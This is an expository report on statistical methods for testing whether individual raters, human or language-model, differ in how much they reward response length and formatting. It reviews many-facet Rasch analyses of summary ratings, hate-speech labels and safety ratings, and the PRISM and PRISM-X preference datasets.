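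The mixture changes if the model already allows raters to differ in another way. Suppose each rater has their own position effect, and the analyst adds a length slope that may correlate with it. For this case, Verbeke and Molenberghs give an equal mixture of chi-squared distributions with one and two degrees of freedom, which puts the 5% threshold at 5.14. The SAS manual *The GLIMMIX Procedure* warns that the distribution is a mixture of chi-squares only in special cases. All these results assume large samples. When the results may not apply, an analyst can simulate datasets in which raters do not differ and see how often the statistic is as large as the one observed.

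### One rater, 40 pairs

Suppose a rater judges 40 pairs of responses, and under the pooled model the longer response has a 55% chance of winning in each pair. The expected number of wins for the longer response is then 22, but the rater picks it 30 times.

The residuals add up to 30 − 22 = 8. Each choice provides 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 units of information, so 40 choices provide 9.9. The departure is about 8 / 9.9 = 0.81 logits, and its standard error is 1 / √9.9 = 0.32. The z value is therefore about 0.81 / 0.32 = 2.5, and the two-sided p-value is 0.011.

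The departure of 0.81 is a first approximation. The rater's choice rate of 75% corresponds to log-odds of 1.10 and the expected rate of 55% to log-odds of 0.20, so the exact difference is 0.90 logits. Its standard error, recalculated at 75%, is 0.37, which gives almost the same z value. Either estimate would count as large by the Educational Testing Service's boundaries.

A p-value of 0.011 would be fairly good evidence if the analyst had singled out this rater in advance. It is weaker evidence if the rater is the most extreme of 100. Even if none of the 100 had a real departure, about one would be expected to have a p-value this low by chance, and the probability of at least one is about two-thirds.

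Holm's correction accounts for this. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 100, the next with 0.05 / 99, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The first step uses the same threshold as the Bonferroni correction that Eckes applied to examiners, and the later steps are slightly easier to pass. Here the first threshold is 0.0005, which corresponds to a z value of about 3.48. The rater's p-value is 22 times that threshold. To pass, the rater would have needed to pick the longer response 33 times out of 40.

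The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Holm's because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, rather than the chance of having any. Zilinskas and colleagues used it when testing several features at once. Applied to the 100 raters, it would flag this rater if at least 22 others had p-values as low or lower. That seems a reasonable standard for deciding whose labels to read again, but Holm's is safer for deciding whose work to discard.

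### How many labels a test needs

A rater whose departure is not significant after the Holm correction may still be biased, because 40 pairs are too few to detect most departures. For example, a true departure of 0.4 logits would raise the rater's chance of picking the longer response from 55% to about 65%. With 40 pairs, an uncorrected test at the 5% level would detect this departure only 24% of the time, and the first Holm step about 1% of the time.

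A test detects a departure of 0.4 at least 80% of the time if the departure is at least (z + 0.84) times its standard error, where z is the test's threshold. The 0.84 allows for random error, since the estimate falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true departure in 80% of samples. At the 5% level, z is 1.96, so the multiple is 2.80. The required information is (2.80 / 0.4)² = 49, which takes about 200 pairs at 0.2475 per choice. At the first Holm step, the multiple is 3.48 + 0.84 = 4.32, and the rater has to label about 470 pairs. The table applies the same calculation to other departures.

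| True departure (logits) | Chance of picking the longer response | Pairs needed at the 5% level | Pairs needed at the first Holm step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | – | – |
| 0.2 | 60% | 790 | 1,890 |
| 0.4 | 65% | 200 | 470 |
| 0.8 | 73% | 50 | 120 |

At 470 pairs each, 100 raters would produce 47,000 labels. The target of 0.4 logits is modest, just below the boundary at which the Educational Testing Service stops calling DIF negligible.

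Small samples also exaggerate the departures that reach significance. With 40 pairs, an estimate must exceed 0.62 logits to be significant even without correction, so the test flags a true departure of 0.4 only when the estimate is more than 50% too large. A random-slope model reduces this problem by pulling uncertain estimates towards zero. If departures in the pool have a standard deviation of 0.4, the model would shrink this rater's estimate from 0.81 to about 0.5.

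With the same labels, an analyst can detect that raters vary in their taste for length much more easily than identify which raters depart from the average. Suppose 100 raters label 40 such pairs each, and their departures have a standard deviation of 0.4 logits. About three raters would pass the first Holm threshold, but the likelihood-ratio statistic for random slopes would be around 63 (using a normal approximation), far above the required 2.71. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the statistic would be around 6, which is still usually enough, and with 0.1 it would be below 1.

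Ignoring that variation also understates the uncertainty in the pooled weight. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.4, treating all 4,000 labels as independent gives the pooled preference for longer responses a standard error of 0.032, but the true figure is about 0.051. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals for Compar:IA do not account for users who voted repeatedly.

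### Threats to identification

A significant departure can come from something other than the rater's taste for the feature. Suppose each extra 100 words adds completeness that the model does not measure and that a typical rater values at 0.3 logits. A specialist who values completeness twice as much will appear to have a length departure of 0.3, even without caring about length at all. Zilinskas and colleagues also warn that controlling for length can remove a genuine signal of quality.

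Having raters label the same pairs helps only in part. Suppose raters X and Y judge the same 200 pairs and disagree on 60. X picked the longer response in 40 of these, and Y did in the other 20. Their preferences for the longer response then differ by log(40 / 20) = 0.69 logits, with a standard error of 0.27. The quality of the responses cancels out in this comparison, but the same difference could appear if X pays more attention to completeness than Y does. Ruling that out requires experiments that randomly change one feature and leave the rest of the response unchanged.

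The prompts can differ between raters too, especially when raters write their own. Someone who asks for essay plans may have good reason to choose long answers, and someone who asks for capital cities may not, so the model would give them different departures even if they had the same taste. In the Compar:IA votes, the association between bold text and winning was substantially smaller in conversations of several turns than in those of one. Because users decided for themselves whether to continue, Zilinskas and colleagues treat this difference as descriptive, not causal. If older users had longer conversations, an analyst comparing age groups could mistake this difference for an age difference in the taste for bold text. Assigning prompts to raters at random prevents the problem. Otherwise the analyst can let the length weight vary by type of prompt, which helps only as far as the types capture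 the differences between prompts that affect raters' choices.

The effects of features that occur together are difficult to separate. When Zilinskas and colleagues tested lists alone in the Compar:IA data, a one-standard-deviation difference in the number of list items was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 6.6% when they added the other formatting features to the model, and to 1.7%, which was no longer significant, when they also added length and measures of language. The figure for bold text fell proportionally less, from 27.0% to 19.0% and then to 11.0%.

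Those estimates come from more than 127,000 votes, and an individual rater's labels contain far less information. If the differences in length and list items have a correlation of 0.8 across a rater's pairs, separating the two weights takes 1 / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.8 times as many labels, so the 200 pairs in the earlier calculation become about 560. Leaving lists out of the model avoids the need for extra labels, but then a rater who likes only lists will appear to like length.

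Raters also differ in how consistently they choose. A careless rater's choices are more random, which shrinks all of their weights together. If the pooled length weight is 0.3 and a rater's noise halves every weight, that rater's length weight will be 0.15. The model will estimate a departure of −0.15, although the rater values length relative to quality as everyone else does. Woods and Harpole (2014), in *How Item Residual Heterogeneity Affects Tests for Differential Item Functioning*, note that popular DIF tests implicitly assume equal noise in both groups, and that this assumption has received little attention.

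One possible check is to compare raters by the ratio of their length weight to their quality weight, since noise shrinks both equally. This requires a good measure of quality and many labels per rater. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that attempts to separate differences in noise from differences in weights are misguided. Still, some results are hard to attribute to noise. The rater in the worked example could reach 75% through consistency alone only if all of their weights were about five and a half times the average.

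Finally, departures are relative to a reference. Adding 0.2 to the pooled weight and subtracting 0.2 from every rater's departure leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the model needs a constraint, usually that the departures average zero. With that constraint, a departure of zero means that a rater is typical of the pool, and the same person could have a different departure in a different pool. *The Bayesian Spatial Bradley–Terry Model* (2020), which compares how groups of judges see the deprivation of urban areas, needs a similar constraint on its group effects.

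In a small pool, an unusual rater also shifts the reference. Suppose nine of ten raters have no preference for length, the tenth has a weight of 1 logit per 100 words, and all ten label the same number of similar pairs. The pooled weight will be about 0.1, so the tenth rater's departure will be about 0.9 and each of the other nine will have a departure of about −0.1, as if they were biased against long responses.

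## Summary ratings and hate-speech labels: Rasch models applied to AI data

Researchers have begun to fit many-facet Rasch models to people's ratings of AI outputs and to ratings produced by language models. Most of this work estimates one constant severity per rater, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns may be unrealistic. One study of hate-speech labels drops that assumption and tests an interaction between raters and a content feature, but that feature is the group a comment targets, not length, formatting or confidence.

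### Adjusting the ratings of OpenAI's summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how OpenAI trained language models to summarise text using a reward model. OpenAI also released ratings of the summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed the ratings for news articles in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 articles on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality, using a scale from 1 to 7, giving 6,312 ratings. The summaries came from 19 "policies": 17 language model set-ups, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

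At least two raters marked 371 of the summaries. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and this version counts large disagreements most. Raw agreement looks better, with two raters giving exactly the same mark for accuracy 68.5% of the time, but most raters gave so many 7s that much of this agreement could be chance.

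Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then fitted a many-facet model that gives each rater a severity and their own thresholds between marks. The thresholds capture centrality, a habit of staying in the middle of the scale. A rater with this habit needs a very good summary before giving a 7 and a very bad one before giving a 1, so their thresholds lie far apart. Rater 10 stood out as both severe and central.

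The adjustment changed which policies ranked highest. T5 is an 11-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries, and the "news-trained model" in the table has 6.7 billion parameters and was also trained on them.

| Analysis | Leading language models, best first |
|---|---|
| Average mark | T5, news-trained model, 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model |
| Rasch model without rater terms | T5, 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model |
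| Many-facet model | Two human-feedback models (6.7 and 1.3 billion parameters), T5, news-trained model |

In the many-facet analysis, the two human-feedback models also moved above the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some policies had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them, and that others had looked weak because their raters were harsh or stayed near the middle of the scale.

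That explanation is less certain because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A rater's constant severity therefore largely cancels when the summaries are compared, as it does in pairwise choices. It can change the ranking only where the summaries were unevenly divided among raters. Part of the change also appeared in the model without rater terms, so correcting for raters cannot explain all of it.

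Another possible cause is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each policy. They tried a single model with policy as a facet, but could not estimate it. Each separate fit has its own zero point, so comparing policies requires a step that links the fits, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do not describe one. They call their results a proof of concept.

### Severity that changes from policy to policy

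In the separate fits, each rater's severity varied noticeably from policy to policy, which amounts to a rater-by-policy interaction. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish plot this variation but do not test whether it exceeds sampling error, and some of the plotted points are based on few ratings.

If the variation is real, length is an obvious possible cause. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that the human-feedback models' news summaries had about half as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as those of models trained on news summaries. A rater who dislikes short summaries would look severe towards the human-feedback models in particular. The raters who marked the larger of these models, including Rater 10, were severe. The adjustment treats such harshness as a quirk of the rater and raises the model's score to compensate. But if the short summaries left out important facts,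 the harsh marks were partly deserved.

OpenAI's own checks also suggest that length mattered in this project. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and a separate group of people chose between the original and edited versions. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored both versions too. Across all edits, it scored the improved version higher almost as often as people preferred it (82.8% against 84.1%). When the improvement made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. This shows a length bias in the reward model but doesn't identify which labellers it came from. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did not test length as an interaction.

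### Testing sensitivity to the target of a comment

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the many-facet model to language models as raters. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, such as whether a comment was insulting, dehumanising or a call for violence. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions. All nine were less "severe" than the median human rater, which here means they were more inclined to call a comment hateful.

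To test whether a model's severity depends on the group a comment targets, Sachdeva and Boudol first fitted the many-facet model to the human ratings alone. This gave every comment a hatefulness score and every question a difficulty. They then selected 5,990 comments with at least four raters, at least 75% of whom agreed on a single target. The targets fell into 14 groups defined by gender, race or ethnicity, religion, or sexuality.

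Next, they fitted the ratings from the nine language models, keeping the hatefulness scores and difficulties fixed at their human values so that they could compare how the models treat different target groups on comments that people judged equally hateful. Each model received an overall severity and one interaction term for each target group, giving 126 interaction terms in all. Exponentiating a term gives an odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means that the model is less likely to rate comments about that group as hateful than its overall severity predicts, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite.

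Of the 126 terms, 82 were significant. Chance would produce only about 13, even at the 10% level, the loosest threshold Sachdeva and Boudol mark. A joint test gave a chi-squared of 2,723 on 135 degrees of freedom. Without interactions, a value near 135 would be typical.

All nine models had ratios below 1 for comments about Muslims, and most did for comments about Jewish people. The ratios were generally above 1 for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, models with higher scores on a general capability index were generally less likely to label the comments as hateful, while all the lower-scoring models were more likely to.

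Sachdeva and Boudol show the individual odds ratios in a heatmap and mainly discuss their direction, so the number of significant terms can make the effects seem larger than they are. The cells contain about 530 to 7,960 ratings. If each rating provides 0.2 units of information, a ratio of 1.05 is significant at the 5% level in the largest cell, and a ratio of about 1.21 is significant in the smallest. The true thresholds are probably higher, because a model's ten answers about one comment are not independent.

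The study gives clearer effect sizes for question order. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the ten questions, so that the one about genocide came first, and estimated each model's severity again. Four models became significantly more severe, with odds ratios from 1.31 to 1.84. At a ratio of 1.84, a model with a 50% chance of giving the higher of two adjacent answers would have a 35% chance after the reversal. The comments were the same both times, so differences between them cannot explain the change.

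Other features of the comments could explain part of the effect of target identity. For example, comments about one group may contain more slurs, and a model that reacts strongly to slurs would then seem sensitive to the group. Changing only the target of a comment would separate the two effects.

The human scores also limit what the interaction terms can show. When all nine models label comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than expected, the models may be flagging too many of these comments, or the human raters may have flagged too few. As with the examiners, each term is relative to the rater's own average.

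*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) fitted a separate Rasch model for each of eight social groups, using human raters' labels of posts that mentioned the group. This gave each rater eight scores for their tendency to label posts as hateful. A rater who ranks high among the others for one group and low for another shows a rater-by-content interaction.

### What agreement statistics miss

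Agreement statistics cannot distinguish careless raters from careful raters with different standards. For example, Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, analysed safety ratings of chatbot conversations from the DICES dataset, using 5 of its 123 raters and 100 of its 350 conversations. The raters had answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to questions about different kinds of harm. Their average intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement, was only 0.24, which could suggest that they were answering almost at random.

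In the many-facet model, each rater was reasonably consistent, with infit between 0.89 and 1.16, but their severities spanned 2.49 logits. As with hate speech, a severe rater here is slow to report harm. For the same conversation and question, the odds of giving the higher of two adjacent answers were about 12 times as high for the most lenient rater as for the most severe. In the model, "unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm, so the three-point scale worked almost like a yes-or-no question. Niu and colleagues argue that the differences in severity may reflect legitimate views about harm, in which case developers should not automatically correct them.

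The estimates are probably less precise than they look. One of the six ratings in the analysis was an overall safety rating computed from the raters' other answers (*DICES Dataset*, 2023), so the analysis counts those answers twice. Niu and colleagues also found that the six ratings did not measure a single trait, so one severity estimate per rater may not show that a rater is strict about misinformation but lenient about bias. They did not report a test for such interactions.

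High agreement can be misleading too. The nine models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study agreed well on whether a comment called for violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the thresholds between their answers were out of order, which means the five answer options did not work as steps on a scale.

Correlation with human marks does not measure severity, since subtracting 100 points from every mark leaves the correlation unchanged. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preprint by Sunkavalli, 12 language models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Severity also changed in each of five comparisons between an older and a newer model, by up to 133 points. Results for a language model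 used as a rater may therefore not apply to its successor.

### Making length the tested feature

Each of these analyses could test length with fairly small changes. In the summary ratings, all 19 policies would go into one model, with each rater's departure from the pooled length weight, d(j), multiplied by the length of the summary, x:

log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = B − D − C − F(k) + d(j) × x

A policy facet is unnecessary because every summary has its own quality B, which also absorbs the pooled effect of length. But, as with the examiners' essays, a summary with only one rater provides almost no information about d(j). The 371 summaries with at least two raters provide only about 50 per rater, which is at best enough to detect large departures.

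The four criteria would help in interpreting the results. A longer summary can cover more of an article, so a rater may have good reason to give it a higher mark for coverage. It is harder to justify coherence marks that rise with length more for one rater than for others.

In the hate-speech analysis, length would replace the target groups, and each language model would need a single length weight instead of 14 interaction terms. That weight would again be relative to the human scores, which already include any reward people give to length. To test formatting, raters would have to judge chatbot responses instead of social media comments, and a program could count the headings and list lines. Confidence is harder to count, so several people would have to label how confident each response sounds. The analyst could then keep only the responses on which the labellers mostly agree, as Sachdeva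 and Boudol did with target identity.

The full DICES data would suit such a test better than the sample of five raters, because every rater rated every conversation. An analyst could split the 350 conversations into halves with longer and shorter chatbot replies, then compare each rater's severity in the two. If each yes-or-no answer gives about 0.2 units of information, the difference in severity has a standard error of about 0.24 logits. A test at the 5% level would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.67 logits, before any correction for testing many raters.

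Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, come closest to testing length. They fitted one many-facet model to eight human raters of news summaries and another to 17 language models rating the same summaries. They looked for ratings that were far from expected among the language models but not among the people. Summary length and how strongly the summary compressed the article helped only modestly to predict these cases. Because the analysis averaged the absolute size of the residuals (the differences between actual and expected ratings), it cannot show whether the language models rated long summaries too high or too low. Keeping the sign of the residuals and relating them to length separately for each rater would test for rater-by-length interactions.

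Any such test also needs a reliable measure of quality. Sunkavalli found that language models seemed to mark weak essays too generously and strong essays too harshly. But an essay with a very high human mark has often been marked generously by chance, so a second mark will tend to be lower even if nobody is biased. To check for this, Sunkavalli took four sets of English essays, each marked by two people, grouped the essays by the first rater's marks and compared the language models' marks with the second rater's. The pattern held in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. In a length test, noisy quality scores would make it harder to tell whether a rater favours length or pays closer attention to quality.

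## The PRISM dataset: do individuals differ in how much they reward length?

Chen and colleagues tested directly whether people differ in how much they reward length, using ratings of chatbot responses from the PRISM dataset. They found that people do differ, and that part of the difference persists from one conversation to the next. But a typical participant held only six conversations, which is too few to tell which individuals favour length.

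### How PRISM collected its ratings

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, using the crowdworking site Prolific in late 2023. The participants answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, and 1,396 of them went on to talk to language models. The researchers asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about the person's values and two about something controversial.

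The rater wrote an opening prompt, and up to four models, drawn at random from 21, answered it. The rater scored every answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100, which the rater did not see. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, and at each later turn the rater scored two alternative answers from that model.

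Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers to about 50 words, partly so that length would not distort the ratings. This only partly worked. The median answer in Chen and colleagues' sample had 57 words, and when Kirk and colleagues regressed scores on properties of the text, answers with more characters scored higher. The regression, which also included numbered lists, line breaks and refusals, explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Kirk and colleagues recommended that later studies separate the effects of style from differences between participants, models and conversations.

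### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Chen and colleagues did this with 29,347 answers to the opening prompts of 7,978 conversations. Their model is

rating = a(c) + w1 × x1 + … + w12 × x12 + m + p + error

Here a(c) is a constant for conversation c, and x1 to x12 are features of the answer, each with its own pooled weight. The term m stands for the language model that wrote the answer, and p stands for the answer's position on the screen.

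The constant accounts for whatever the answers in a conversation share, including the prompt and the rater's severity, so severity cancels out as it does in pairwise choices. The term m accounts for stable quality differences between the 21 models, so the length weight does not simply reflect better models writing longer answers.

A program computed the features from the text. Length is the logarithm of the word count, so going from 30 to 60 words counts as much as going from 60 to 120. "Lists and headings" counts list lines, headings and lines in bold, also on a logarithmic scale. Other features approximate qualities named in the survey. For relevance, the program measured how similar in meaning the answer was to the prompt. None of the twelve features measures how confident an answer sounds. The closest ones are based on cautious phrases and phrases in which the model refuses or calls itself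 an AI.

Chen and colleagues divided each feature by its typical spread within a conversation to make the weights comparable. Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher (standard error 0.31), compared with 3.69 points for relevance and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the score by 2.14 points, and cautious phrases made no difference. In later turns, where both answers came from the same model, longer answers still scored higher, with a weight of 1.84.

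These effects are modest compared with the spread of ratings within a conversation, where a rater's highest and lowest scores typically differed by 52 points. The models' identities and positions alone explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%.

### Separating lasting tastes from passing ones

To see how raters differ, Chen and colleagues added random slopes at two levels. For length, the weight of rater j in conversation c becomes

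w + d(j) + e(j, c)

where d(j), the rater's departure from the pooled weight w, now covers only what lasts from one conversation to the next, and e(j, c) is a further departure that applies to that conversation alone.

Without e(j, c), the model would overestimate how much raters differ. Suppose raters have no lasting differences, but each rater's length weight varies from conversation to conversation with a standard deviation of 0.17. Their averages over six conversations would still have a standard deviation of about 0.07, which the model would count as lasting differences between raters.

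Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model of this kind for each feature. They first divided each person's ratings by the spread of that person's ratings within conversations. Otherwise, someone who uses the whole slider would seem to care more about every feature than someone who stays near the middle. On this adjusted scale, the pooled length weight is 0.23. The table shows some of the results, with spreads as standard deviations on the adjusted scale.

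| Feature | Pooled weight (rating points) | Lasting spread between raters | Spread between conversations | Likelihood ratio for lasting spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 103 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 30 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 16 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Phrases of caution | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1 |

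The likelihood-ratio statistic for length is far above 2.71, the threshold for a single test at the 5% level. Five of the twelve features, including length and lists, remained significant after Holm's correction.

The lasting spread in length weights is large compared with their average. Raters one standard deviation above the average have a weight of 0.40, and those one standard deviation below have a weight of 0.06. If the weights follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, about 9% of people have a negative length weight, so they rate longer answers lower, other things equal. This share is calculated from the estimated average and standard deviation (zero lies about 1.35 standard deviations below the average), and Chen and colleagues did not identify any such people.

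Raters are more divided on lists and headings, although these matter less overall. In unadjusted rating points, the lasting spread is 1.97 and the pooled weight is 1.93, so the same arithmetic implies that about 16% of people rate responses lower for using them.

Taste for length also varies about as much between one rater's conversations as it does between raters. On these estimates, a rater's true length weights in two conversations would correlate at only about 0.5. For lists and headings, the estimated spread between conversations is almost zero, which suggests that raters' taste for them is steadier.

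### Could something else produce the spread?

To check the test, Chen and colleagues simulated 100 datasets in which raters had no lasting differences in their length weights. The largest likelihood ratio was 5.7. When the simulated raters also differed in how erratic their ratings were, the largest was 7.8, still far below 103, and the test gave false alarms in 9% of datasets instead of the intended 5%. In another 50 simulated datasets with a true spread of 0.17, the test detected the spread every time.

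PRISM raters wrote their own prompts, so a difference in prompts could look like a difference in taste. The pooled length weight rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones. So someone who habitually writes long prompts would seem to have a lasting taste for long answers. When Chen and colleagues let the weights vary with prompt length and type of conversation, the lasting spread between raters in the length weight barely changed, and the likelihood ratio fell only to 92. This rules out prompt length as the main explanation, but raters may still differ in the kinds of question they ask.

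Careless rating could also cause the spread in length weights, since it shrinks all of a person's weights together. But the pooled weight on relevance is about two-thirds as large as the one on length, so if carelessness alone produced the spread of 0.17 for length, relevance should have a spread of about 0.11. The estimated spread for relevance is close to zero, which makes this explanation unlikely.

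Differences in how much people value information are harder to rule out. Raters tended to describe longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. The text features meant to capture quality often did so poorly. For example, the density of numbers and names was almost unrelated to how factual raters found an answer. Answers were around 57 words long, so extra length may often have added useful detail. A rater with a high length weight may therefore want more information without liking padding.

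### Why six conversations cannot identify a rater

Chen and colleagues also tried to estimate how much weight each rater gave to length. They randomly split each person's conversations into two halves, estimated the weight in each half and compared the two estimates across raters. The estimates were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.018 for length and an average of 0.021 across the twelve features.

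This seems to contradict the finding that people differ, so Chen and colleagues simulated the procedure with the same numbers of conversations and answers as in PRISM.

| Lasting spread in length weights | Average split-half correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| As estimated (0.17) | 0.044 |
| Twice as large | 0.133 |

Even if raters differ as much as estimated, the expected correlation between the two half-sample estimates is only 0.044. Lasting differences account for about 4% of the variation in these estimates, and the rest comes from random error and passing changes. Chance can move such a correlation by a few hundredths, so the observed 0.018 is compatible with both the estimated spread and no spread at all.

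The random-slope model can still detect differences because it uses the ratings of all 1,396 people together, although each person gave only about 21. A simple correlation may also count everyone equally, including people whose estimated weights are very unreliable because the answers they rated barely differed in length. The random-slope model gives these people little influence.

The two halves also allow an estimate of the spread that needs fewer assumptions. Random errors in the two halves are independent, so if the two estimates tend to be high or low together, the cause must be lasting differences between raters or their prompts. The covariance of the estimates therefore measures the variance of those differences. For length, this moment estimator gives a variance of 5.9 squared rating points, with a 95% interval from −10.2 to 19.9.

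The interval includes zero, so this method does not confirm that people differ in how much they reward length. It is also consistent with the random-slope model, whose variance of about 19 on the same scale lies just inside the interval. A variance of 5.9 would mean a standard deviation of 2.4 points instead of the random-slope model's 4.4, and only about 1% of people would have a negative length weight.

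Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for lasting differences comes mainly from the random-slope models, which they added after writing their analysis plan and describe as exploratory.

### Raters who asked for shorter answers

Written feedback is separate evidence that the differences are real. After each conversation, raters described what had been good or bad about it. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to search these comments for requests for shorter or longer answers. They found that 7% of raters asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% asked for longer answers at least once.

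For each conversation, Chen and colleagues then calculated the share of the rater's other conversations with a request for shorter answers, minus the share with a request for longer ones. Raters with a higher net share gave length less weight. The coefficient was −6.16 points (standard error 1.54), so a rater who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would have a length weight about 3 points lower than a rater who made no requests. The link held, with a coefficient of −3.50, when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. A rater's comments on some conversations therefore help predict how they score length in others, which would be unlikely if their tastes did not last.

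Requests for shorter or longer answers explain only a small part of the differences between raters. A one-standard-deviation change in the net share shifted the length weight by 0.78 points, which accounts for about 3% of the variance that the random-slope model estimates. The rules also missed most requests, particularly indirect ones. Based on an independent coder's reading of a sample of comments, the rules found an estimated 22% of requests for shorter answers and 18% of requests for longer ones.

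Puzzlingly, requests in a conversation showed no detectable link with the length weight in the same conversation. A single comment is a noisy measure of a lasting preference, so one would expect a weaker link. Raters were also commenting on the whole conversation, whereas the length weight concerns only the opening answers.

The survey asked people how much they valued qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, but their relative priorities did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length. Developers who want to know whether a user prefers short answers would probably do better to ask directly.

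### Predicting a rater's next ranking

If individual weights are useful, they should help predict which answers a person will prefer. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,309 raters with at least four conversations. They set aside one conversation at a time and predicted which answer the rater had scored higher in every pair of its answers with different ratings. A model with only pooled weights, estimated from other people's ratings, was right for 65.8% of pairs. They then added different kinds of information about the rater.

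| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add the rater's own feature weights | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add requests and other written feedback | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add the rater's taste for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

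Personal feature weights did not improve the predicted order, even though Chen and colleagues pulled the uncertain estimates towards the pooled weights. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra correct prediction in every 770 pairs. The interval for this gain only just excludes zero and is not corrected for the number of comparisons.

The more flexible pooled model had a gain more than eight times as large, without using any information about the individual. It used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can capture effects that a straight line misses, such as a preference for length that levels off. Part of its gain came from training directly on pairs of answers instead of separate ratings.

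Adding raters' demographics and experience with AI to the model made its predictions worse, probably because the extra terms fitted accidental patterns in the training data. Groups may still differ in how much they reward length, because the model included many characteristics and features at once and the resulting noise could have hidden a real difference.

Personal weights did slightly reduce the error in predicting the ratings themselves, but more accurate estimates do not always differ enough from the pooled model's to reverse the predicted order of two answers. A developer with only a few conversations from each person would probably gain more from improving the pooled model than from fitting personal weights.

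These results all come from short sessions with models from late 2023, which wrote much shorter answers than many current chatbots. A rater who prefers an 80-word answer to a 40-word one may not prefer 800 words to 400, so the spread in length weights could be larger or smaller today.

### PRISM-X: the same people two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants in September 2025 for *PRISM-X*, which tested whether a language model trained on a person's own ratings suits that person better. They compared four models: a generic Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a version trained on everybody's PRISM ratings, a version that also learned a short numerical code for each participant, and a version given a written description of the participant in its instructions. Each participant wrote a prompt, saw an answer from all four without knowing which was which,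 and picked a favourite.

Participants picked the personalised version in 31.8% of trials, the pooled version in 28.5%, the generic model in 22.0% and the version with a written description in 17.7%. The difference between the personalised and pooled versions was small and not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). When participants later rated whole conversations from 0 to 100, the personalised version scored significantly higher than the pooled one, by 1.5 points. As in Chen and colleagues' predictions, most of the benefit came from pooled data.

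Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer still multiplied the odds of its being picked by 1.57. Both trained versions wrote about 355 characters on average, against 306 for the generic model. If length itself caused the preference, those 49 characters would raise the odds by about 25%, which is most of the pooled version's 31% advantage over the generic model. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the pooled version's advantage shrank sharply, but the personalised version kept a significant one. A person's old ratings therefore seem to contain some useful information beyond a general taste for longer answers. Because 1.57 is an average over participants, it does not show whether those who rewarded length in 2023 still did so in 2025.

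When shown the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But their taste for length could have changed even if their general preferences did not.

### How consistent are a rater's own scores?

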